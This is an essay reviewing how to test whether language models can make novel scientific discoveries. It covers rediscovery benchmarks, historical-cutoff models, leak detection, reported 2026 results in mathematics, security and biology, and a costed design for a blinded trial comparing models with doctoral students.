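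The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 80 percent of the time on questions where they considered a prediction feasible without running the experiment, compared with 5 percent where they considered it infeasible. The models were right about 20 percent of the time even when their confidence was very high. The experts would therefore have been more useful to a laboratory that wants to skip predictable experiments, although the models had similar overall accuracy. The strongest models in the test, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging which outcomes they can predict.

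Models get less information in *ProjectionBench* but score much higher. Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026) took 45 recent papers on materials and asked models without internet access to predict the conclusions. A model first saw only the topic and the research question, then also the null hypothesis (the assumption that the effect in question does not exist), and finally the experimental procedure as well. GPT-5 split the predictions and the real conclusions into single claims and compared them. With only the topic and the question, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards covering the paper's claims and penalizes contradicting them.

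A score of 0.7 does not mean that GPT-5.4 could have replaced the experiments. The scale gives partial credit, and in a study of plant fibers in plastic, the model got the main relationships right but also predicted an optimum treatment level that the paper did not report. GPT-5 had also extracted each research question from the finished paper, so the question's wording may hint at the findings. Above all, many results are unsurprising, and a specialist may also be able to predict them from the question alone. Lew and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

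These benchmarks also expire once developers train new models on the papers, because a correct answer may then come from memory. A model's stated training cutoff is not a reliable guide to whether it has seen a paper, because its knowledge can end at a different date.

### Models that have read only old texts

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that several groups have built models with historical cutoffs, but none has come close to passing such a test.

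Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He described physical observations to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, an important step towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

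The model talkie was trained on more text, about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether it could learn to program, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few examples in Python and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a small share of the problems, all with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is an inference about something not in its training text, but it is far from a scientific discovery.

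Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that larger models of the same kind would also fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which generalizes from many observations. He argues that Einstein must have relied on abduction, because he had too few observations for induction and deduction can't supply its own premises. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's premises, but argues that it is structurally incapable of forming them.

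An experiment that Zhang describes seems to support Zahavy. In July 2025, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues took data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws and gave it to an AI model of orbital mechanics. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. One model's failure does not establish a structural limit, though, and GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules in ARIA's test, where it had to form the hypotheses itself. Those rules were much smaller discoveries than general relativity, so Zahavy could be right about great theories and wrong about most research.

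Models with historical cutoffs can't settle the matter yet, because they are weak. The five that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared with modern ones have between 0.3 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on much less text than a leading model. Scanning errors make the shortage of text worse. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books is only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. They estimate that they can collect enough text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That system made no great discoveries with modern knowledge, so there is little reason to expect a model of similar ability to make them with the knowledge of 1911.

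The cutoff date also determines how much the model has left to discover. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle (which the elevator thought experiment illustrates), and a first prediction that gravity bends light. Training data with that cutoff could contain some of the premises that Zahavy considers the hard part if they included German journals, but talkie's data are mostly English.

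### How testers look for leaks

A historical model can also pass by accident if its training data includes later texts. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still has information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways modern text can get into historical training data. Libraries add stamps and catalog entries to old books, editors add notes, and websites add text of their own. Later training can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers often use a modern model to teach a new one how to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade and converse with their model, talkie. Luo and colleagues instead built their model's practice answers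 from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of function words.

To look for leaks that remain, they measured how surprised the model was by descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(*P*) / *b*

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the description and *b* is its length in bytes, roughly the number of letters. If surprise rises from 1 to 1.2 for a description of 100 bytes, the model considers the text about a million times less likely. Historical models were more surprised by events after their cutoff, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly level. Luo and colleagues also asked the historical models directly what they knew about 1,744 of the events. A correct answer about a later event indicates a leak.

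Later events may be surprising only because their descriptions use modern words. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reduces this problem by using official annals, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describe years before and after the cutoff in a similar style. For each period, the test divides the model's surprise by that of a modern model, so passages that are hard for every model count for less. It then compares the ratio for events after 1840 with the ratio for events up to 1820.

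These checks detect a general leak well, but a single document can ruin a discovery test. One misdated physics textbook could contain the whole of general relativity and still hardly change the model's average surprise at thousands of historical events. A tester should therefore also search the training data for the discovery's own vocabulary and equations, and ask the model about the discovery in several ways before the test begins.

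### What a rediscovery shows

If no answer has leaked, a rediscovery shows that a model can infer something it has not read. Mathematical results have already shown that models can do this, so known-answer tests are now more useful for measuring how often models succeed and where they fail. In DiscoverPhysics, for instance, Wiemann and colleagues compared experiments chosen by the agent with random ones, and found that the strongest models learned more from the experiments they had chosen.

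A rediscovery test does not show whether a model can choose a question worth asking, because the testers have usually chosen the question. Their choice also gives the model valuable information. A model that is given the elevator thought experiment and asked to explain gravity does not have to work out that gravity is the problem or that the thought experiment matters, and it can assume that an answer exists.

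The free exploration by Yang and colleagues comes closest to testing this choice. When they told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each one, its discovery rate rose from 16.7 percent (7 of 42 runs) to 28.6 percent (12 of 42). The difference could easily be chance (*P* is about 0.3 if the results are treated as separate groups). Even with the clue, the model failed in 30 runs, so finding the question was not its only difficulty.

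A known answer can also make graders reject good work that reaches a different answer. In 1912 and 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity that Einstein took seriously, although observations later ruled it out. A model that proposed Nordström's theory from the texts of 1911 would fail Hassabis's test, even though physicists at the time would have considered it serious new research.

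## Discoveries reported outside experiments

Most discoveries that people credit to language models came from someone using a model on a real question and announcing the result, not from an experiment. Nobody knew the answer in advance, so these discoveries avoid the main weakness of rediscovery tests. However, companies and researchers rarely report how many other questions the model failed to answer.

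### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest cases, because a proof settles whether a result is correct. The broadest count comes from djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the count appeared in early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. The pace therefore rose from less than one problem a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

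Ranking by mentions is a reasonable way to choose problems that mathematicians already cared about, and the solutions are too recent to have had much effect on the ranking. But the 32 percent is a success rate per problem. The rate per attempt is unknown because nobody has counted the attempts. People also deserve some of the credit, since djbinder attributes the recent solutions to AI systems and to humans with heavy AI assistance.

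djbinder found no support for the common suspicion that models mainly find counterexamples, which a long search can turn up without much understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release, or 21 percent.

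### Three results about the Riemann zeta function

Three AI results from 2026 concern the Riemann hypothesis and are easy to confuse. The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the points where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeros in this strip all lie on its center line, where the real part is 1/2.

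| Month | What the result establishes | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| August | At least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the center line (the previous bound was 41.6%) | A research version of Claude |
| October | No zero has a real part above 7/8 | An internal OpenAI model |
| November | All the zeros lie on the center line | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude |

The August result began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that Claude failed, but Claude improved the bound while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. A bound of 67.2 percent does not establish where the remaining third of the zeros are.

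The 199-page proof from October shows that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the center line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a sliver that gets narrower farther up the strip. The new result implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, the two bounds are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

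According to Leech and colleagues, the paper presenting the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined a proof of this result that did not also prove the full Riemann hypothesis. A model can therefore reach a very surprising result by combining known techniques. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

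Nobody has yet done this for the November proof of the hypothesis itself. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it only as code for the proof checker Lean. The code has 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in Lean. The mathematicians who certified the proof used several checkers, so it can be wrong only if all of them have bugs that nobody has noticed. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is new, correct and of great interest to mathematicians, but it doesn't yet meet the stricter standard of giving a human reader an insight to build on.

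Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, a person was about to solve the problem anyway. Claude's proof would be just as new, but it would be poor evidence that AI can prove theorems that people cannot.

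In May 2026, x2ever reported that an AI agent in a personal project had completed more than 200 self-directed research cycles on the Riemann Hypothesis over six months without finding a proof (*200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting*, 2026). Because one agent ran every cycle on the same problem, these failures count for little more than a single failed trial.

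Expert opinion was no more reliable. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, had estimated a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### One solution by ten thousand agents

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress that he and Alpöge had made on the same problem. Both teams used Lean to check their work. Buckmaster held back one of his results because Lean had not finished checking it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. In November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution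 than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's solution came from a swarm of 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars in computing power, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If the agents shared their findings, they made one attempt together, and a large research group would be a fair comparison. If they worked separately and OpenAI kept the one that succeeded, it had one success in 10,000 attempts. The cost is the same either way, so it is a safer basis for comparing the swarm with the October results, almost all of which came from one agent and one prompt.

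### Counting the attempts

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of its model Astra. The company said that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per solution (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Without the number of problems Astra attempted, the ten solutions support the claim that it can solve open problems, but not any claim about how often it succeeds. The $200 figure may also leave out failed attempts. If it does, and Astra failed on nine problems for each one it solved, at the same cost per attempt, the real cost was about $2,000 per solution.

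Several other projects have reported both the number of attempts and the number of successes. Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems, with only the problem statement and, in some cases, a generic prompt. He got "a few results I consider nontrivial" and published two. He reported the number of problems more carefully than the number of successes, but the results suggest a success rate of several percent for a 2025 model.

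An agent described on the website Backlist attempted 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The table compares these runs with OpenAI's October release and with its entry in the first round of First Proof, the challenge with ten unpublished solutions.

| Run | Problems attempted | Solved | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
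|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, First Proof | 10 | at least 5 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Agent on Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.2–4.8% |
| Same agent on OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | 6.6–11.8% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | 8.4–10.2% |

The same agent succeeded 3.5 times as often on the OEIS conjectures as on the Erdős problems, a difference far too large to be chance. A success rate therefore depends on the set of problems as well as the model. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45 percent, compared with 9.3 percent in October. Nobody can tell whether the later problems were harder without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems each time.

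First Proof has a high success rate partly because mathematicians had already solved its problems, so each had a proof that people could find. Its great advantage is that the organizers chose the questions and announced how many there were, so a company can't quietly drop the ones its model failed. But ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and OpenAI's model had help from staff.

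For the October release, the success rate depends more on the definition of success than on chance. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that the 372 results are groups of related manuscripts, 722 in all, which can include supporting arguments and alternative proofs. By October 10, only 42 percent of the results had a complete proof in Lean. Counting only those lowers the success rate from 9.3 percent to 3.9 percent, far outside the confidence interval around the first figure. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly, so some of these proofs may not solve the originals. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

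The release also mixed results obtained under different conditions. OpenAI said that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than the average of three hours' computing. It can be listed as a discovery, but it should not count toward the standard procedure's success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on attempted problems along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. That is more than most announcements offer, but the summaries cover only successes, so readers can't use them to study the failures.

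A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and someone had merely rediscovered or verified the solution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it isn't novel research. A tester who uses such a list should search the literature for every problem beforehand, or at least for every problem the model solves.

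The agent spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem. If it spent an average of $300 per problem attempted, each of the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000 when the failed attempts are included.

Some public websites collect failures as well as successes. Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent, uses a proof checker to judge submissions, and keeps a "graveyard" of rejected attempts with the reasons. TheoremDB stores permanent records of proofs and attempts. Volunteers choose their own problems and agents, so the overall success rate on such a site would be hard to interpret, but anyone studying a particular problem can see which approaches have already failed.

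### Discovery rates in different fields

METR avoided the problem of selective announcements by counting all public discoveries, whoever made them. In August 2026 its researchers compiled records from software security, mathematics and algorithm design, and checked whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. If models were making many important discoveries, the totals should have risen faster.

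The sharpest rise was in reported discoveries of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers might exploit. The table covers the data transfer tool cURL, the encryption library OpenSSL, the browser Firefox, and Microsoft's products.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date given | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 18 |
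| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 26 |

Discoveries formally credited to AI account for much of the rise at cURL and OpenSSL but little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. In the latter two cases, people may have used AI without saying so, or they may have searched harder by other means. For cURL, 14 of the 15 AI credits are based only on the finder working for an AI security company.

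Many of the new findings are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. METR cautions that exploitation can come months or years after publication, so the gap may narrow.

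In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but considered the evidence weak. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a leading preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had contributed to three solutions to problems on established lists, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of Stephen Smale's 18 problems. The number of solved Erdős problems also increased, although the solution dates are unreliable and an earlier increase in 2024 has no good explanation. This part of the review is out of date because it appeared before the Navier–Stokes solution, the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder's count is much stronger evidence of acceleration.

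METR examined seven data series on the optimization of algorithms and found no clear acceleration. AI had contributed five improvements in a public competition to train a small language model quickly, but they made up a small part of the total progress. In a competition to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by 23 percent, which is not unusual for that competition. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual pace, and only one change to it was credited to a language model.

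These results are surprising because a program can score each attempt automatically, which should suit systems like FunSearch. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, another of its systems that search for better algorithms, had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made an important part of Gemini's software 23 percent faster and cut the model's training time by 1 percent. However, people, not AI, made every improvement, including the latest in 2024, to the best proven limit on how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size.

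In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five problems they attempted, at very little cost. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent, but even that rate would make the lack of acceleration in METR's series puzzling.

### Why the fields differ

METR offers four possible explanations. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than for other discoveries. In April, for example, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million in credits for its model Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities. Models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, because of their training or the nature of the task. Companies may be keeping discoveries secret. Finally, progress may only look faster in fields with better data.

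Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the trend in algorithms that make AI cheaper, since these are worth a lot to the companies that find them, but not for the flat trend in chess, where few companies would gain from hiding an improvement. Separating the effect of spending from the effect of ability requires knowing how much was spent. For example, if people spent ten times as much on finding vulnerabilities and found five times as many, the number found per dollar fell by half.

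The series also differ in what they count as a discovery. A minor vulnerability counts if nobody has reported it before, while an improved algorithm counts only if it beats every earlier one. A model that produces a lot of competent work could therefore multiply the number of reported vulnerabilities without improving on the best existing algorithms.

METR also lists reasons why controlled tests of discovery are hard to interpret, and the mathematical results provide examples of each. The choice of problems affects both the success rate and the importance of a success. Contamination is possible if an old paper already contains a solution. Results depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use, which ranged from three hours of ChatGPT Pro to a swarm of 10,000 agents. It is often unclear how much of the work came from the model and how much from its scaffold or human experts.

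Experts may have contributed to a discovery even if the prompt was simple. Sumner's request to Claude contained no mathematics, and AlphaEvolve's developers write that it does not need extensive expert supervision for each new problem. But METR points out that experts may have helped by choosing the problem, training the model or checking its answer.

These difficulties are a reason to design tests carefully rather than rely on announcements. A tester can choose the problems and set the computing budget in advance, and can record who did what, while a reader of an announcement has to trust what the company chose to report.

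### The disputed DNA pattern

A dispute over a discovery in biology shows what happens without such a record. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its biology laboratory had used AI agents to find an unusual system in the DNA of viruses. According to the company's account, as reported in *Anthropic descubre enzimas con Claude* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 candidate genes and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a repeating pattern, which led to the discovery of the system that Anthropic named ART.

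The pattern resembles CRISPR, a defense system in bacteria that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The function of ART is still unknown. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying to identify it in the laboratory.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already had the finding. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his claim that his unpublished doctoral work described the pattern first. Perfil dates the earlier research to 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. This raised the suspicion that the model had learned about the pattern from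 those conversations, which Anthropic denied.

Who found the pattern first matters for scientific credit, but less for judging the model. If the agents had no exposure to Mestre's work, they showed the same ability whether or not he found the pattern first. But the finding would be poor evidence of ability if his conversations had reached the model, through its training or in some other way, even though Anthropic announced it first.

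The public evidence doesn't establish whether there was a leak. Two groups that search viral DNA for repeating patterns may well find the same one, so the match alone isn't proof. Anthropic's denial may be true, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to confirm it.

Biologists raised a different objection, that finding a pattern is the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports them. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but only in 2007 did an experiment show that they help bacteria resist viruses. A program can find repeated DNA without understanding it, and a genome contains many repeats that do nothing interesting. The agents' contribution would be more impressive if they had picked this pattern from among many because they had good reason to expect it to have an important function. If experiments show that ART does nothing interesting, the pattern may be new and real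 but not much of a discovery.

The reports also don't make clear how Anthropic's biologists and the agents divided the work. Hunt (2026) puts "Claude-led" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and the phrase could cover very different amounts of human help. The biologists may have told the agents only to look for something new, or they may have chosen the family of genes and the kind of pattern to look for.

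A record made in advance would have answered most of these questions. To establish who was first, Mestre could have deposited a dated copy of his finding or a dated cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that can prove a document existed on that date without revealing its contents. Anthropic could have recorded the agents' instructions, the dates and sources of the model's training data, and whether that data included conversations with users. It could also have defined success and promised to report on all 20 candidates. The number of candidates matters because one important system among 20 would be a much better result than one among 200,000.

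No such record would prove that the model could have found the pattern on its own, but an experiment could test this. Anthropic could take an older model whose training ended before Mestre's team first discussed the work with Claude, give it the same database and instructions, and repeat the search several times. If the older model also found the pattern, the conversations were not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

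## A full experimental design and its cost

Measuring how often a language model succeeds at novel research requires a fixed set of open questions, a count of every attempt, a human group working under the same conditions, and graders who don't know whose work they are reading. No published experiment seems to combine all four. The execution study by Si and colleagues comes closest, since they registered their hypotheses in advance, assigned ideas at random and hid the source of the ideas from reviewers. But they covered only one field, and people did all the work after the idea stage. Extending their approach to whole projects in ten fields would cost about $2.9 million if each project took 100 hours, and at least seven times as much if each took a year.

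### The claim and the layout

The tester first has to write down the claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and others none, along with a template for specifying the population, treatment, comparison and outcome. For research by models, the claim might be that in a random sample of fields, a named model in a named scaffold finds correct, previously unknown answers to open questions in a larger share of trials than doctoral students do. The students would have the same teaching as the model and about the same budget.

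The claim has to name the scaffold as well as the model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the benchmarks' rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 or higher, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A tester who tries only one scaffold therefore learns much more about that combination than about the model itself.

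The design has ten fields, four teaching methods, three supervisors in each field, and four questions for each combination, which makes 480 questions. One copy of the model and one person attempt each question after the same supervisor has taught both by the same method, giving 480 pairs of trials. Each combination has four different questions instead of four runs of one question, because runs on the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

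As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, even a model fixed to one version can give different outputs for the same input. To measure how much this affects the results, the tester can run the model four more times on 20 of the questions, for another $240,000.

If all the trials were independent, 480 per group would be just enough to distinguish a 5 percent success rate from a 10 percent one at the usual threshold (*P* below 0.05). The guidelines for randomized trials recommend a stricter threshold for new claims (*P* below 0.005), which would require about 740 per group. The usual threshold is defensible for a single comparison the tester registered in advance, but a result between the two thresholds should count only as suggestive.

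### Sampling fields and questions

The tester could start from an existing list of fields, such as those in which universities award doctorates, and sort them into three groups by how long it takes to check a result. A program can check a formal proof in minutes, an analysis of existing data may take days to repeat, and a biological experiment can take months. Drawing three fields at random from the fastest group, four from the middle group and three from the slowest ensures that the test includes slow fields.

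The test should include fields that need a laboratory, even though they add to the cost. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe each test in biomedicine as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A test restricted to mathematics would cost less, but it would probably overestimate how well models do elsewhere, because a model can generate thousands of candidates and discard the failures only if checking them is quick and inexpensive. In laboratory fields, the model and the students should both send written instructions to the same technicians, so that differences in laboratory skill don't affect the results.

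The tester asks researchers outside the project for questions they would like answered and could imagine someone answering in about 100 hours of work. Each researcher also states what would count as an answer, and a panel rates the importance of the questions before anyone attempts them. With 100 questions per field, the tester can search the literature, remove the questions it already answers, and draw 48 of the rest at random. The random draw prevents the tester from favoring questions that seem to suit the model.

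The wording of the task also has to be final before the first trial. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that details of a task that make no difference to people can make it easier or harder for an AI. A tester who rewrites an unclear question after watching the model misread it has helped the model, unless the students get the new version too.

Famous open problems are a poor choice for this experiment. So many were solved in the second half of 2026 that someone outside the experiment might well solve one during the trial, and a participant could then find the answer online. This will sometimes happen with obscure questions too, and the tester should then drop the pair, whichever of the two was ahead.

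### Teaching

The four teaching methods could be written instructions alone, worked examples, tasks of increasing difficulty with a supervisor's corrections, and fine-tuning on those tasks and corrections. The first three can be used with people as well as models. The closest human equivalent of fine-tuning is probably working through all the training examples as exercises with answers. The match is imperfect, so the tester should report the fine-tuning results separately. Including fine-tuning also limits the test to models that outsiders can fine-tune.

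Every supervisor uses all four methods, in random order. If each used only one, a method might appear better merely because its supervisors were better teachers. The supervisors teach with practice projects and never see the test questions, which the model and the students then work on alone.

Suppose a supervisor spends 20 hours teaching each model and 20 hours on each class of four students. With four methods, this comes to 160 hours per supervisor and 4,800 hours for all 30. The tester can copy the taught model four times, once for each question. The copies share any misunderstanding the model picked up, whereas students in the same class may misunderstand different things. The model's trials are therefore less independent than the students', and the analysis has to allow for this.

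### The human group

Developers of AI tests often neglect the human comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, mostly on questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) mentions a claim of better-than-human image classification that rested on a single human annotator. It recommends giving people and machines matched tasks, running a pilot, reporting how much people's results vary, and excluding the research team from the sample. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), testers should also state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, and how their conditions differed from the model's.

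Doctoral students in each field who have finished their coursework would be a reasonable human group. They are much easier to recruit than professors, and the comparison is meaningful because universities expect them to produce original work. The tester assigns them at random to questions, methods and supervisors within their field.

Equal spending is easier to define than equal time, since an agent can read hundreds of papers while a student reads one. Each student project would cost about $2,660, as in the execution study, where researchers earned $20 an hour for an average of 103 hours plus a $600 bonus. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents $3,000 of model credits for six days. Both groups should also have the same access to literature, software and computing power.

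Whether the students should be allowed to use language models depends on the claim being tested. If they are allowed, the experiment compares a model working alone with people who have its help. Banning language models makes the comparison cleaner but less like current research, and some students will probably cheat. The guidelines for randomized trials list such unsanctioned use among the main threats to these experiments. Monitored computers would reduce it. Adding a third group of 480 students with access to the model would allow both comparisons, for another $1.4 million plus the cost of the model.

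Many participants will also leave. At the completion rate of the execution study (43 of 66), the tester would have to recruit 737 students to get 480 finished projects. The tester should replace students who leave for unrelated reasons and count the others as failures. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure would understate the human success rate, since many would leave for personal reasons, while ignoring all of them would overstate it if some left because their question was too hard. The same rule can apply to the model, with a new run after a software fault but a failure recorded if the agent gives up.

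### Blind grading and the search for earlier work

Reviewers shouldn't know which papers came from the model, so every paper needs the same format and a similar style. The code and logs are harder to disguise, because an agent's log looks nothing like a student's, so a separate team can check whether they support each paper's claims and give reviewers only the verdict. At the end, reviewers guess whether the model wrote each paper, which shows how well the blinding worked.

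A paper succeeds if at least three of its four expert reviewers agree that it correctly answers the question by the standard set in advance. The reviewers also score partial progress. The tester should mix in a few dozen papers whose quality is already known, some good and some with a serious hidden error. Without them, if no paper by the model succeeded, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the reviewers reject everything.

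AI reviewers can help find errors but shouldn't make the final judgment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers raised more significant problems than the top-rated human reviewer, but their criticisms were less often correct. An expert could therefore start by checking each problem an AI reviewer raises.

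Every paper that passes goes to two specialists who try to find the result in earlier work. They should assume it isn't new, as the experts who looked for plagiarism in model proposals did, and contact the closest match's authors. The specialists treat both groups' papers alike and don't know which group a paper came from.

### Registering the plan and every attempt

Running another model trial is easy, so a tester can keep changing the prompt until the results look good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this danger by simulating 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, depending on the model, the prompt and other choices.

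Vaccaro's remedy is a template that researchers fill in and publish before they collect data. They record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on retries, the rules for excluding a response and the main statistical test. They also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilots. Researchers may try fifteen prompts before they find a good one, which is fine as long as they tell readers.

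A tester who registers a plan can still leave out failed runs, so an outside organization should assign each trial a number before it starts and publish the complete list at the end, including trials that crashed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also recommends recording every human intervention, releasing the logs and reporting costs.

Fujimura came close to this with five runs of an agent that chose its own research questions. He registered four in advance and reported every run. The other was an earlier pilot, which he decided to include only after seeing three of the later results. He disclosed this, so readers can leave the pilot out if they think the decision was biased.

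### The budget

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trials | 480 | $3,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Human projects | 480 | $2,660 | $1,276,800 |
| Reviews | 3,840 | $50 | $192,000 |
| Total | | | $2,908,800 |

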